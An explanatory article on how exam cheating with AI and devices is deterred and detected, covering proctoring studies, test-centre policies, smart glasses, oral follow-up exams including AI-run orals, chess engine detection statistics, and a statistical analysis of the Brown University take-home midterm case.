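Students generally believe that proctoring deters cheating. In a survey for *Examining the Examiners* (2021), 63% agreed that online proctoring made them less likely to cheat, and 26% disagreed. Only two respondents said proctoring software had ever accused them of cheating. Most thought cheating was still possible, particularly with a second device. Most of the Twente students expected Proctorio to deter cheating, even though it had caught none of the cheaters among them. Bergmans and colleagues compare online proctoring to a placebo, which helps because people believe in it.

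Survey answers about one's own honesty are weak evidence, but a study of actual exam answers supports the same conclusion. In *Catching Cheating Students*, Levitt and Lin (2019) found strong evidence that at least 10% of the students on a science course at a leading university had copied from each other. When the university assigned seats at random and increased monitoring, the copying virtually disappeared. Random seating may explain much of the drop, since it separates friends.

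One set of experiments found that students cheated less without supervision. King (2024), in *OISE co-led research challenges long-held assumptions about exam supervision and academic integrity*, describes four randomised studies with more than 700 university students, led by Li Zhao at Hangzhou Normal University and Kang Lee at the University of Toronto. As few as 7.9% of students cheated in an unsupervised exam, compared with 22.7% when a teacher was present. Lee thinks students behaved better because the examiners had trusted them. Reminders about academic integrity reduced cheating in both conditions.

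These results may be compatible. A teacher who is merely present could take away students' sense of being trusted without making cheating much riskier, while closer monitoring could make it risky enough to deter them. This explanation is a guess, and the results might differ in an exam with more at stake. It is also unclear how well this applies to AI. A proctor in a hall can see a student looking at a neighbour's paper but is much less likely to notice a well-hidden device, so a student who knows this has less to fear.

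Scores also tend to be lower under supervision. Nine of the 14 studies in *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* found this, but stress could lower supervised scores even if no one cheated.

Proctoring can also put off honest people. Bergmans and colleagues cite an experiment by Karim and others with 295 participants, in which 30% of those assigned to a proctored test withdrew, compared with 19% of those assigned to an unproctored one. Some of the additional people who withdrew may have planned to cheat, but others presumably didn't want a stranger watching them at home.

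Proctoring that deters candidates because they believe it works may also lose its effect if they learn that proctors miss most violations and respond to the rest with a warning. Bergmans and colleagues expect online proctoring to stop casual cheating, such as two friends openly working side by side, but not cheating by students who are confident in their technical skills.

### Back to the test centre

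Some examining bodies have decided that remote supervision is no longer good enough. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) stopped selling most remote sittings of its on-demand exams in November 2025. In *Withdrawal of remotely invigilated exams*, ACCA announced that its session exams, which everyone takes on set dates, would also move to exam centres from March 2026. It still offers remote exams in countries without a centre and for one diploma in sustainability. Candidates who need adjustments for a disability get them in the centre.

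ACCA attributes its decision to the pace of technological change. It described AI as having brought the problem to a "tipping point", according to Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026). It has not published a detection rate or an estimate of how many remote candidates cheated to support this. Since most of its candidates already used centres, it could also make the change more easily than an organisation that tests mainly online. Other British bodies have chosen differently. The Association of Taxation Technicians, for example, kept its online exams, explicitly banned AI tools and requires webcam monitoring.

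ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* reports that the Law School Admission Council decided to require most candidates for the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, to test in person from August 2026. Candidates who live more than 180 miles from a test centre, or who have medical needs that a centre cannot meet, can still test remotely with a live human proctor. In August 2025, 39% of the 26,559 candidates tested remotely. The council acted after a scandal over services that helped people cheat on the remote test in mainland China, so its decision is evidence about organised cheating more than about chatbots.

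Caveon's figures suggest that test centres are more secure than remote exams, but still not secure. Proctors in centres caught 18% of the testers who had brought in a phone, always after the testers had photographed questions. Remote proctors caught about 4% of those who used one. A centre also controls the computer and the network and can check a candidate's identity in person, but its main weakness is what candidates carry in.

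Employers who interview by video have a similar problem. An interviewer is like a live remote proctor with only one candidate to watch, which should help, but the camera still shows little more than a face, and the interviewer is busy asking questions and judging the answers. None of the experiments above tested interviewers, so interviewers' detection rates may differ. Employers can also hold a later round in person, which gives them a fresh sample of what the candidate can do without AI, even if it doesn't reveal earlier AI use. Candidates who know this round is coming also have less to gain from hiding AI help in the video rounds.

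### Smart glasses

Smart glasses look much like ordinary glasses but can contain a camera and a connection to an AI system, which brings the problem of the second device into the exam hall. The News International's *Smart glasses could drive next wave of exam cheating, UK watchdog warns* (2026) reports that devices are already involved in the most common form of cheating by students in England's exams. Ian Bauckham, who heads the exams regulator Ofqual, warned that traditional invigilation was never designed for wearable technology.

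There have been several cases involving smart glasses in 2026. Global Times' *Guangdong university punishes students for using smart glasses to cheat in exams* (2026) reports that South China Agricultural University disciplined several students for bringing smart glasses and other devices into their finals. Staff there now check students before they enter, and students say the staff look especially closely at black-framed glasses. Jung (2026), in *As AI glasses get harder to detect, universities scramble to update exam*, describes a string of cases in South Korea, where universities are rewriting their rules. Otago Daily Times' *Uni student caught wearing smart glasses in exam* reports that staff caught a university student in New Zealand wearing a pair.

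These are all people who got caught, so the cases show that the glasses are in use but not how widely. An assessment expert in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) goes further than the evidence in calling the New Zealand case "the tip of the iceberg" and arguing that wearable AI has dealt exams a death blow. Centres can inspect glasses at the door, but how well this works depends on how often staff can tell a smart pair from an ordinary one. Caveon's testers got phones past check-in about half the time, which is discouraging because phones are easier to recognise than smart glasses.

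Inspections can also harm honest candidates. Many people can't read an exam paper without their glasses, so a centre that wrongly confiscates a pair may prevent its owner from taking the test. Before relying on such checks, an exam board could measure how often staff miss smart glasses and how often they stop ordinary ones by sending volunteers wearing each kind through check-in.

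## Oral follow-ups

Proctors look for hidden help while candidates work. An examiner can also question candidates about their work after they submit it. British universities call this a viva, and computing courses call it a code walk-through or code review interview.

The examiner first reads the student's essay or program, then asks questions specific to it, choosing each new question in response to the last answer. Memorising a chatbot's summary of the work helps a student only with the questions they foresaw. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an AI examiner at Bar-Ilan University in Israel that works this way. It asks three questions about specific lines of a student's program, and the student has 16 minutes to type the answers. It scores each answer from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more makes the next question harder, and 2.5 or less makes it easier.

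One student's program contained a function that received a signal from the operating system and did nothing with it. The examiner asked why the function didn't print the result itself. The student gave sensible practical reasons but missed the main one, that printing isn't safe at that point, and scored 3. The student answered the next two questions better, the second of which was hard, and finished with 91 out of 100.

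### Writing it, understanding it and doing it again

A good oral might persuade an examiner that the student wrote the work, understands it, or could do it again unaided. One of these can be true while another is false.

A student can have a chatbot write a program and then study it until they can explain every line. They still may not be able to write another themselves, since following a solution is easier than finding one. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an online workshop where about 70 computing teachers compared experiences. One had examined a student like this and felt that the grade should be lower, but couldn't say why. Others replied that the student deserved credit if the rules allowed AI, and that otherwise the penalty should be for breaking the rules, not for the oral. The teacher's unease still seems reasonable if the assignment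 was also supposed to show that the student could write such a program, because explaining one doesn't show that.

An examiner who wants to test whether students could do the work again has to make them do some of it. The instructors in *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) usually let students see only the problem statement during the interview, because a clever student can quickly learn copied code well enough to discuss it. The instructors may ask the student to rewrite a small part of the code or solve a simpler variant of the problem on the spot.

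A student who wrote the program, understands it and could write it again may still freeze in the oral and show none of this. Some teachers at the workshop had seen students break down on "what if" questions about work they had done themselves. A poor answer can come from weak understanding, weak communication or both.

The Bar-Ilan system therefore rates understanding and authorship separately. For authorship, it looks for details that only someone who had worked on the code would be likely to mention, so a student can defend a bad decision badly and still count as the probable author. One student's code looked strongly machine-generated, but the student explained it well, scored 92 and had their authorship recorded as "established". That label is too strong, because someone who had studied generated code closely could have given the same answers. Another student couldn't explain a line in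 a loop and then said they hadn't written it, and that admission is far better evidence about authorship than the failed answer.

The system recorded authorship as "not established" in 19 of 461 exams. Nobody knows how many of those verdicts were right. The course allowed AI, and the authorship rating didn't affect grades.

### Three questions about a proof

Suppose a student submits the standard proof that √2 is not a fraction. If √2 were a fraction p/q in lowest terms, then p² = 2q². So p² is even, which makes p even, and we can write p = 2r. Then 4r² = 2q², so q² = 2r² and q is even too. But p and q can't both be even if the fraction is in lowest terms.

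*Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends asking what breaks when a condition changes, and having students repair a failed argument or judge a plausible false proof. An examiner could base a follow-up on each of these three tasks.

| Question | Possible answer | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Why must p be even if p² is even? | "An odd number squared is odd." | The student understands the step, or has learned a stock explanation |
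| | "It's a known fact." | Very little, so the examiner should ask for the reason |
| √4 is 2, which is a fraction. Where does the proof fail if 4 replaces 2? | "p² can be divisible by 4 when p isn't, as with p = 2." | The student knows which step the argument depends on |
| | "4 is a perfect square." | True, but the student hasn't found the faulty step, so the examiner should ask for it |
| | "It doesn't fail." | The student doesn't understand the proof, which would now show that 2 is not a fraction |
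| Without looking at your proof, can you show that the cube root of 2 is not a fraction? | "p³ = 2q³, so p is even, and then q is even." | The student can adapt the method unaided |
| | A correct start, then silence | Unclear until the examiner has offered a hint or more time |
| | No start at all | No evidence that the student could do it again, though nerves may be the reason |

The examiner also has to accept correct answers that aren't on the list. A student might give the equally good answer that with 4 in place of 2, p is still even, but the algebra then gives r² = q², which doesn't make q even.

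None of these answers shows who wrote the proof. The examiner could ask what the student tried first, but a student can invent a false start, and the examiner can't check it without a draft or a process log.

Examiners must also decide whether students may look at their work while answering. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) gives teaching assistants a six-and-a-half-minute script in which the student first restates the problem and describes the solution in plain English with the code hidden, then explains the code with it on screen. Hiding the work stops students from reading answers off the page, but it also tests memory, which is hard on honest students who finished the assignment weeks ago.

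### Nobody has measured the error rates

No published study seems to have measured how often a real oral exposes assisted work or wrongly discredits honest work. Such a study would randomly assign students to work with or without AI, then test whether examiners who didn't know which students had used AI could tell the two groups apart.

The closest evidence on oral follow-ups comes from an experiment in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), in which 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. When the researchers asked them to quote from their own essays, 83% of the ChatGPT group couldn't, compared with 11% of each of the other groups, according to Education Week (2025). If failing to quote were treated as a sign of AI use, the test would have a detection rate of 83% and a false-positive rate of 11%. If 100 of 1,000 essays were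 AI-assisted, it would flag 83 of them and 100 of the others, so only 45% of its flags would be right.

Even those rates are uncertain. Each group had 18 people, so 11% is two people, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 35%. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) object that it doesn't explain how the researchers matched quotations to essays, and that reciting a sentence isn't the same as understanding an argument. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants about their arguments, which is much closer to a viva, but didn't report the results.

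Many students couldn't explain their own work before chatbots existed. Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, found that a third of beginners struggled to answer questions about small programs they had just submitted. In *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge* (2023), 79 of 291 students got at least one question about their own program wrong. A few of these students may have copied from a friend, but most presumably hadn't. Suppose 900 students work honestly and 100 use AI. If a third of the honest students explain their work badly, an examiner who treats a bad explanation as proof of AI use would wrongly flag 300 of them. Even if the examiner also flagged all 100 AI users, only a quarter of the flags would be correct.

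Teachers' accounts are more encouraging. One teacher at the workshop said that students who had done the work answered within 30 seconds and knew where to look in their code, while the others spent the full ten minutes searching their own submission. But this teacher presumably judged who had done the work partly from the oral itself, so we can't tell from this account how often such judgments are right. The most convincing cases involve a huge gap between the work and the answers, such as flawless code from a student who can't say what a variable is. Another student, for example, couldn't explain how emoji characters had got into their program.

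The workshop advised giving the submitted work less weight and the oral more when teachers can't prove misconduct. At Bar-Ilan, the oral made up 75% of the grade. This seems a better use of an oral than trying to catch cheating, because the examiner doesn't have to decide who wrote what, though it makes the grade depend heavily on a short conversation.

### How reliable a short conversation is

Much of the evidence on examiners comes from medical education. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam*, a systematic review, reports agreement between examiners of 0.47 to 0.82 on measures such as kappa, where 0 means they agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 means they always agree. If two examiners each pass half the candidates, a kappa of 0.47 means they agree about 74% of the time, and 0.82 means about 91%. Examiner training and standardised exams raised agreement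 from 0.49 to 0.82. Standardisation also narrowed racial gaps in grading.

Follow-up questions that depend on what the candidate has just said are hard to standardise, as *AAPM WGTEACH Report 366*, a guide to teaching medical physics, points out. Oral follow-ups also have to separate poor candidates from average ones, which the report says is harder for examiners than picking out excellent ones.

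A student might have received a different grade if asked different questions, even when examiners agree perfectly about how to grade one conversation. When Sarne and colleagues had their AI grader mark the same transcripts five times, its scores barely changed (a reliability of 0.98, where 1 is perfect). Yet students' scores on two separate exams correlated at only 0.31, though the exams covered different programs and students may have understood one better than the other. Scores from human examiners were similarly inconsistent in a study that Sarne and colleagues cite. Ellis and colleagues (2026) gave 628 beginners two five-minute orals each, and the two scores correlated at 0.34.

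The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable the average of k such exams would be:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between two single exams, and the formula assumes that all the exams measure the same ability equally well. With r = 0.34, averaging two exams gives a reliability of 0.51, and reaching 0.80 takes eight. The medical review similarly found that reaching that level takes six to ten cases or examiners. Ellis and colleagues' two rounds took about 180 staff hours, so eight would take roughly 720.

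Even one round is a lot of work. HERDSA's *Interactive orals at scale* describes a course in which 230 students each had a ten-minute conversation, about 38 hours in total. The organisers also had to find quiet rooms for three straight weeks. Some teachers at the computing workshop call in only a few students each week, without saying in advance whose turn it is.

### Exams run by voice AI

Automating the examiner is the other way to save staff time. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) replaced the final exam of a New York University course with a spoken interview run by AI. The AI examined 36 students in autumn 2025, for an average of 22 minutes each, and 37 in spring 2026, for an average of 30. It asked about the student's own project and then about a business case from the course. It worked from a summary of the project, so unlike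 the Bar-Ilan examiner it couldn't ask about a particular line or slide.

A $99 monthly subscription covered the speech, and grading cost about $0.29 per exam in autumn and $0.96 in spring. A 30-minute exam beyond the subscription's allowance would cost about $3.40. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human graders would have cost about $750 for the autumn group, or $21 a student.

Three AI models, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, each scored the transcript on five criteria. They then read one another's scores and reasons and could revise their own.

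| | Autumn, before | Autumn, after | Spring, before | Spring, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models gave the same score | 29% | 74% | 49% | 86% |
| Krippendorff's alpha (agreement beyond chance) | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

Researchers conventionally want an alpha of at least 0.80. The models reached it only after reading each other's verdicts, so their judgments were no longer independent. The "before" figures are therefore the fairer comparison with human examiners who mark separately.

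An exam goes to a human auditor if Claude and GPT-5 end up more than one point apart on the 20-point total, or if Gemini is more than two points from their midpoint. In spring, this rule flagged one exam in 37. It can't catch a mistake that all three models share, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos say that agreement doesn't establish validity. They hadn't had experts regrade the exams blind, or checked whether the scores were fair to different groups of students. The instructor did grade the autumn exams and was more lenient than two of the models, then accepted most of the stricter scores after reading the models' evidence. The instructor may have accepted them because they were right, or only because the evidence was persuasive.

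The Bar-Ilan exam hasn't been checked against human examiners either, but it seems to measure something that automatic tests of code don't. On one exercise, 99.4% of the programs scored at least 90 on automatic tests, while the same students' oral scores ranged from 15 to 93. On the exercise the whole class took, oral scores correlated at 0.42 with students' average grades across their degree, while code quality didn't correlate with those grades at all. Five students appealed their oral scores, and staff upheld all five appeals.

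Adaptive questions make it hard to prepare answers, but they don't stop someone from supplying answers during the exam. The New York students took the exam wherever they liked and filmed themselves. Ipeirotis and Rizakos concede that neither the transcript nor the video would expose a fluent student who repeated a second AI system's answers. An unsupervised oral exam may therefore measure what students can do with help. Bar-Ilan used a locked-down computer in a room with cameras, which makes live coaching harder.

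### Nerves and second languages

In New York, 83% of the students who answered the autumn survey found the AI exam more stressful than a written one. The software often asked several questions at once, and when students paused for five seconds to think, it interrupted with "Are you there?" Students also described its voice, cloned from a professor's conference speech, as aggressive. After some fixes and a switch to a calmer voice, the figure fell to 63% in spring. In both terms, about two-thirds of respondents or slightly more agreed that the exam had tested their actual understanding.

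Human examiners can also make students nervous, but the evidence is mixed. Sabin, Jin and Smith (2021), in *Oral Exams in Shift to Remote Learning*, found that students in three computing courses reported more enjoyment, hope, pride and relief than anger, anxiety and hopelessness. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites work with large classes where stress fell after the first oral exam. An ungraded practice round might therefore protect some honest students who would otherwise freeze.

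Several of the New York students worried beforehand that the software wouldn't understand their accents. Afterwards, they said the difficulty was putting thoughts into English under pressure. Nobody measured how often the software misheard accented speech, so the effect of accent on scores is unknown. Typing avoids misheard speech, and Bar-Ilan let students choose Hebrew or English. But students there who typed more also scored higher, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.44. Longer answers may show more understanding, or the grader may give fluent writers higher marks.

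A student who had an economics essay translated from Spanish might defend it well in Spanish but badly in English. The right language for the oral therefore depends on whether the mark also certifies the student's English.

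## What scores alone can show

An oral follow-up takes staff time for every student, but an institution already has everyone's scores. If it also knows how well a person was likely to do, it can treat an implausibly good result as evidence of hidden help. This works best in chess, where investigators know which moves an engine would have chosen and how strong the player normally is.

### Engine help in chess

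Chess programs, known as engines, play far better than any human, and a phone can run one. Anyone can put a finished game through an engine and see which moves it would have chosen. According to Oxera's *Computer move?*, the international chess federation, FIDE, uses the detection method built by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international chess master.

A player's high rate of agreement with a chess engine isn't enough to show cheating. At the 2006 World Championship, Veselin Topalov's team accused Vladimir Kramnik of cheating because more than 80% of his moves in one game matched those of the best engine of the time. ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?* recounts that Regan confirmed the figure but found that many of those moves were more or less forced. Once he left them out, Kramnik's agreement with the engine was normal.

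Regan's model allows for this by estimating how likely a player is to find each move. An engine first gives every legal move a value, measured in hundredths of a pawn. The model combines these values with a few numbers that describe the skill of a typical player at a given rating, and produces a probability for each move. It uses almost no other information about chess, as Regan's slides *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* explain. If pₜ is the probability that a player with this rating chooses the engine's favourite move in position t, and the player actually agreed with the engine M times, then

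z = (M − Σpₜ) / √(Σpₜ(1 − pₜ))

As in the watermark test, z is a number of standard deviations, here measuring how far the player's agreement with the engine exceeds what the rating predicts. Agreeing with the engine adds only 0.05 to the surplus for a forced recapture with a pₜ of 95%, but 0.7 for a subtle move with a pₜ of 30%. Regan then corrects for the dependence between a player's successive decisions. A second test compares the average value the player lost per move with the loss the rating predicts.

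If a player has an even chance of matching the engine on each of 100 moves and matches it on 70, the z-score is 4. Regan's *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* puts the natural frequency of such a performance at about 1 in 31,574.

Those odds aren't conclusive if officials found the player by screening everyone. Suppose they screen 100,000 performances, 10 of which involved heavy engine use. With a threshold of z = 4, they flag those 10 and about 3 honest ones, so nearly one flag in four is wrong. With a threshold of z = 5, they expect 0.03 false flags. Regan's slides *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* therefore require a z above 5, or "maybe 4.75 or 4.5", before a score can indicate cheating by itself. Arbiters can use lower scores to decide whom to watch or to support other evidence. If an arbiter has already seen a player looking at a phone, a z of 4 is much stronger evidence, because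 nobody had to search through thousands of players to find it.

These odds also depend on honest results following a bell curve far out into its tail. Regan checks this with millions of randomised trials on artificial players at all rating levels, as he describes in *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*.

A high threshold can miss a strong player who cheats, because such a player may need very little help. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains* (2022), an engine's advice on a move or two can be enough to win a top-level game. In a 30-move game where each move has a 50% chance of matching the engine's choice, advice on two moves adds one expected match and raises z by only about 0.4. The same help in each of nine games would raise the combined z by about 1.1, far below 5.

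A normal score is therefore weak evidence of honesty. In 2022, tournament organisers in St. Louis asked Regan to check the recent play of Hans Niemann, whom then world champion Magnus Carlsen suspected of cheating. TIME reports that Regan found Niemann's play within the expected range for his rating but did not call this exoneration.

### Supervised and unsupervised exams before modern AI

Students don't have a rating built up over many supervised games, so the closest substitute is a supervised score from the same or similar students. In *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, Topaz and Bahl (2026) review several comparisons from before students had today's AI assistants.

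In 2020, Steger and colleagues combined 49 studies of ability tests, covering more than 100,000 people. Unsupervised scores were on average 0.20 standard deviations higher than supervised scores, enough to move a typical test taker from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The difference was largest on tasks with answers that were easy to look up. In the few studies that tested the same people both ways, the two scores correlated at 0.58, so some of the people who did best at home did not do best under supervision.

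Dendir and Maxwell found a larger gap in a 2020 study of 648 students in two online courses that had introduced webcam proctoring. Average scores were 18.6 percentage points lower in economics and 13.5 points lower in geography than in earlier, unsupervised terms. The researchers attribute the drop to webcams deterring cheating. But they compared different groups of students, and being recorded may also have made students nervous.

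Chan and Ahn (2023) reported the most reassuring result. They studied about 2,000 students in 18 courses that had moved online during the pandemic, and found that scores on unsupervised exams correlated at 0.59 with the same students' supervised scores. They concluded that cheating was either not widespread or did little to raise scores. Newton replied that Chan and Ahn's supplementary results showed unsupervised scores 0.4 standard deviations higher overall, and 0.7 higher on multiple-choice questions.

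Newton's objection is a good one because a correlation doesn't change if everyone gains the same number of points. If hidden help added 15 points to every score, the unsupervised exam would still rank students in the same order, but it would overstate what all of them could do. Chan and Ahn's result shows that these exams ranked students in roughly the right order, but not that students earned their scores without hidden help.

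### A take-home midterm at Brown

Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, had never set a take-home exam in more than three decades there. In December 2025 a gunman killed two students on campus and wounded nine. Many students were anxious about sitting in a classroom, so Serrano let his class in welfare economics and social choice theory take its March 2026 midterm at home. The students had eleven hours for a test designed to take two, and had promised not to use books or other help. The course had never drawn more than about 30 students, but 86 enrolled after he announced the format.

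Students averaged 96 on an exam that Serrano had made harder than his earlier midterms, which had averaged between 65 and 80. His graders then put the questions through ChatGPT. According to *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026), ChatGPT gave a convoluted argument by contradiction for one problem that had a short, direct proof, as had dozens of students. Some study partners had also handed in nearly identical papers with the same errors.

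Serrano told the class that the final would be a supervised, three-hour, closed-book exam. If its marks were distributed roughly like the midterm's, the midterm would count. Otherwise he would void the midterm and make the final worth 80% of the grade. Eighteen students then dropped the course and nine more skipped the final. About 22 of these 27 had scored 100 on the midterm.

The 59 students who remained had averaged 95.7 on the midterm. Duke Kunshan University's *AI × LEARNING* (2026) notes that they averaged 48.8 on the final, and that no earlier final in the course had averaged below 65. Three scored zero, and only one scored higher than on the midterm. Serrano lowered the pass mark to 40, but 19 students still failed. He voided the midterm and said publicly that at least 50 students had used AI on it. Svrluga (2026), in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*, quotes him as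 saying it is "basically impossible" to explain the data without massive cheating.

### Are the two exams related?

Other people proposed different explanations, such as exam nerves or a harder final, any of which could lower an average. Topaz and Bahl therefore looked at how students' two scores were related, using anonymised marks that Inside Higher Ed had published. Two made-up classes of four students show why this helps.

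| Student | Midterm | Final in class A | Final in class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Second | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Third | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Fourth | 70 | 40 | 60 |

In both classes, the average falls from 85 on the midterm to 55 on the final. In class A every student loses 30 points, so the correlation between the two scores is 1. In class B the losses range from 10 to 50 points, and the correlation is 0.

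A permutation test measures how often chance would produce a correlation at least as high as the one observed. The researcher leaves the midterm scores in place, reassigns the final scores at random and recalculates the correlation. Four final scores can go to four students in 24 ways. Only one gives a correlation of 1, so chance would produce class A's result about 4% of the time. Thirteen of the 24 give a correlation of 0 or higher, so class B's result is unremarkable.

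At Brown the correlation was 0.06. Topaz and Bahl shuffled the final exam scores 100,000 times, and about 65% of the shuffles gave a correlation at least that far from zero. The changes in score also varied widely. One student gained 4 points, another fell from 100 to zero, and the standard deviation of the changes was 22.8 points.

A permutation test can miss a real relationship in a class of 59, so Topaz and Bahl also tried it on simulated classes where they knew the true correlation. The test detected the relationship 93% of the time when the two exams correlated at about 0.41, but only 23% of the time when they correlated at about 0.16. The Brown scores are therefore good evidence against a relationship as strong as the one in Chan and Ahn's courses, but the test could easily have missed a weak one.

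### The mixture model

Topaz and Bahl then fitted a mixture model, which treats the class as a mix of two kinds of score pairs. In a linked pair, both scores reflect the same student's ability. In an unlinked pair, the midterm score carries no information about the final score, as would happen if a chatbot had completed the midterm. They estimated q, the probability that a pair is unlinked, by finding the value that makes the observed scores most probable.

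Suppose that in the made-up classes, the final in a linked pair averages 30 points below the midterm, with a standard deviation of 10. In an unlinked pair, the final averages 55, with a standard deviation of 20, whatever the midterm was. Class A's finals are then about 30 times as probable with q = 0, where every pair is linked, as with q = 1, where none is. Class B's finals are about 5 times as probable with q = 1 as with q = 0, and no lower value of q fits them better. But the two students in class B who lost 20 and 40 points fit the linked pattern better on their own, so a weight q that fits a whole class well doesn't show which pattern each student fits.

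The best q for the Brown scores was 0.965. Topaz and Bahl warn against reading q as a share of students, so this doesn't show that 96.5% of them cheated. When they fitted the same model to simulated classes in which nobody had received forbidden help, the average q ranged from 0.16 to 0.85, depending on how they had generated the scores. A model that treated the two exams as unrelated also described the Brown scores at least as well as the mixture model did. The permutation test is easier to interpret and supports the main finding without relying on the mixture model.

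### Which innocent explanations survive

Topaz and Bahl turned the rival explanations into numbers and simulated classes in which they were true. They started with the idea that a student's score is ability plus luck, cut off at 0 and 100:

score = ability + luck

Both exams measure the same ability, but luck affects each score differently. The simulations gave students 20 extra points for working at home, then took off 12 for a harder final and 6 for anxiety. These are generous allowances, because Dendir and Maxwell's gap of 10 to 20 points probably includes some cheating.

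| Explanation | What it does to the scores | How well it fits Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, less time or a harder final | Lowers everyone by a similar amount and largely keeps their order | Can explain the lower average, but not the lost order |
| Regression to the mean | Brings lucky midterm scores back towards the student's usual level | Too weak, unless the exams were mostly luck |
| Withdrawals | Removes many of the best midterm scores and weakens the correlation | Too weak in the forms simulated |
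| Students improved or declined by very different amounts | Disturbs the order | Matched the Brown pattern in at most 2 of 300 simulated classes |
| The final tested different knowledge or skills | Can destroy the order completely | Possible, if the exams had almost nothing in common |
| Students got their midterm answers from somewhere else | Can destroy the order completely | Possible |

When the simulation combined the first three explanations, the correlation averaged 0.59. None of the 2,000 simulated classes had a correlation as low as Brown's or losses as varied.

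Topaz and Bahl then dropped their assumptions about the size of each effect and let the average fall by as much as it had at Brown. The simulations produced scores like Brown's only when luck accounted for more than half of the variation between students, and did so regularly only when it accounted for about two-thirds. Some exams may depend that much on luck, but if the Brown midterm and final did, they wouldn't show much about how well students knew economics.

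Because of regression to the mean, a student who scores 100 partly through luck should do worse next time, even without cheating. The size of the expected fall depends on how much of the score was luck. Under Topaz and Bahl's main assumptions, luck alone would leave about 69% of students within 10 points of their first score. At Brown, only two of the 59 were that close.

The withdrawals are harder to rule out. The simulations removed either the 27 most able students or the 27 with the highest midterm scores. Real students may have left because they expected to do badly on the final, which Topaz and Bahl did not simulate. An honest student with a perfect midterm could also have left because a final worth 80% was worse for them than the grading they had signed up for.

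The growth of the course could also explain the low final average, but it wouldn't explain the better midterm results. Pharyngula's *No! You're saying students cheat?* (2026) quotes El País as saying that the class usually attracted few students "but very good ones". The promise of take-home exams may have brought in weaker students, but they should have done worse on the midterm too, particularly since it was harder than usual.

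The remaining explanation is that the final tested different material from the midterm. When Topaz and Bahl simulated exams that tested completely unrelated abilities, 41% of the classes looked at least as extreme as Brown's, but fewer than 1% did when the two abilities correlated at 0.5. The final would therefore have had to test something almost unrelated to the midterm, not just emphasise other topics or reward speed more than patience, even though the same professor wrote both for the same course. Nobody involved seems to have said publicly that it did. The earlier studies also found moderate correlations between supervised and unsupervised work, so the change of format alone is unlikely to have removed the correlation.

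The scores alone can't show whether this explanation or hidden help accounts for the results, or whether any help came from AI or from students copying each other. But dozens of students' exam papers share an odd proof with ChatGPT, which is hard to explain by anxiety or a different final. Together with the scores, the shared proof makes widespread forbidden help by far the most likely explanation, and AI the likely source of much of it. Neither kind of evidence establishes Serrano's figure of at least 50 students.

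### From a class to a student

Suppose investigators somehow knew that 45 students in a class of 60 had used AI, but not which ones, and charged everyone whose score fell by more than 30 points. If the scores of 80% of the AI users and 40% of the honest students fell that far, the investigators would charge 36 students correctly and 6 wrongly. About 86% of the charges would be right, but charging students at random would have been right 75% of the time. Most of the apparent certainty comes from the share of the class known to have used AI, which an honest student can do nothing to rebut.

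Topaz and Bahl refused to publish a probability of cheating for each student, although anyone with the data could calculate one, because they thought a ranked list would look like evidence about individuals when it wasn't. An honest student may have had a bad day at the final, and someone who used AI may also have known the material. The same caution applies to clearing students. Why Evolution Is True's *AI leads to massive cheating at Brown* (2026) reproduces a post by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan giving "props" to three students whose two scores were close. They may well deserve it, but similar scores don't prove that a student worked alone.

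Regan can say more about one chess player because he has many moves, an engine's choice for each and a rating from earlier games. An exam total lacks that kind of detail. Statistical tests for copying on multiple-choice exams use every answer, but even they need a lot of copying to work. In Wollack's 1997 simulations, one such test became reliable only when a student had copied at least 20% of the answers on an 80-question exam, or 30% on a 40-question exam.

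To make a case against one Brown student, an investigator would need to look at that student's paper. The convoluted proof would be a reason for an oral follow-up, but it would not be conclusive, since the student might have learned the method from a classmate.

### What Serrano and Brown did

Serrano sent his evidence to Brown's leadership and, in May, to its academic code committee. Gioino reports that Serrano received a note calling the case "a wake-up call", but Inside Higher Ed, as quoted by Why Evolution Is True, says the committee didn't respond. After he went public in late June, the committee asked him through his department chair for a separate complaint against each suspected student, with a copy of the exam. Serrano thought filing 86 complaints would be "ridiculous", according to API Evangelist (2026), and called the university's response "meek".

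Brown's spokesman, Brian Clark, said the procedure is the same whether a case involves one student or several. He said academic leaders had told Serrano how to pursue the allegations formally, but that Serrano had not supplied the necessary details. In mid-July, Svrluga reported that the university was still looking into the case.

Brown was right to ask for individual evidence before punishing anyone, and Topaz and Bahl defend the university on this point. But Serrano's complaint was also reasonable, because his best evidence showed that the exam had failed, and Brown offered him a procedure for deciding whether individual students had broken the rules. A professor should be able to stop counting an exam that no longer measures anything without first winning dozens of misconduct cases.

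Voiding the midterm solved that problem without accusing anyone by name, and it fits Dawson and colleagues' view that withholding credit from unreliable work isn't a punishment. But honest students lost a mark they had earned. Serrano reduced the unfairness by announcing the rule before the final, though not before the midterm. Topaz and Bahl take no position on whether changing the grading partway through the course was good policy.

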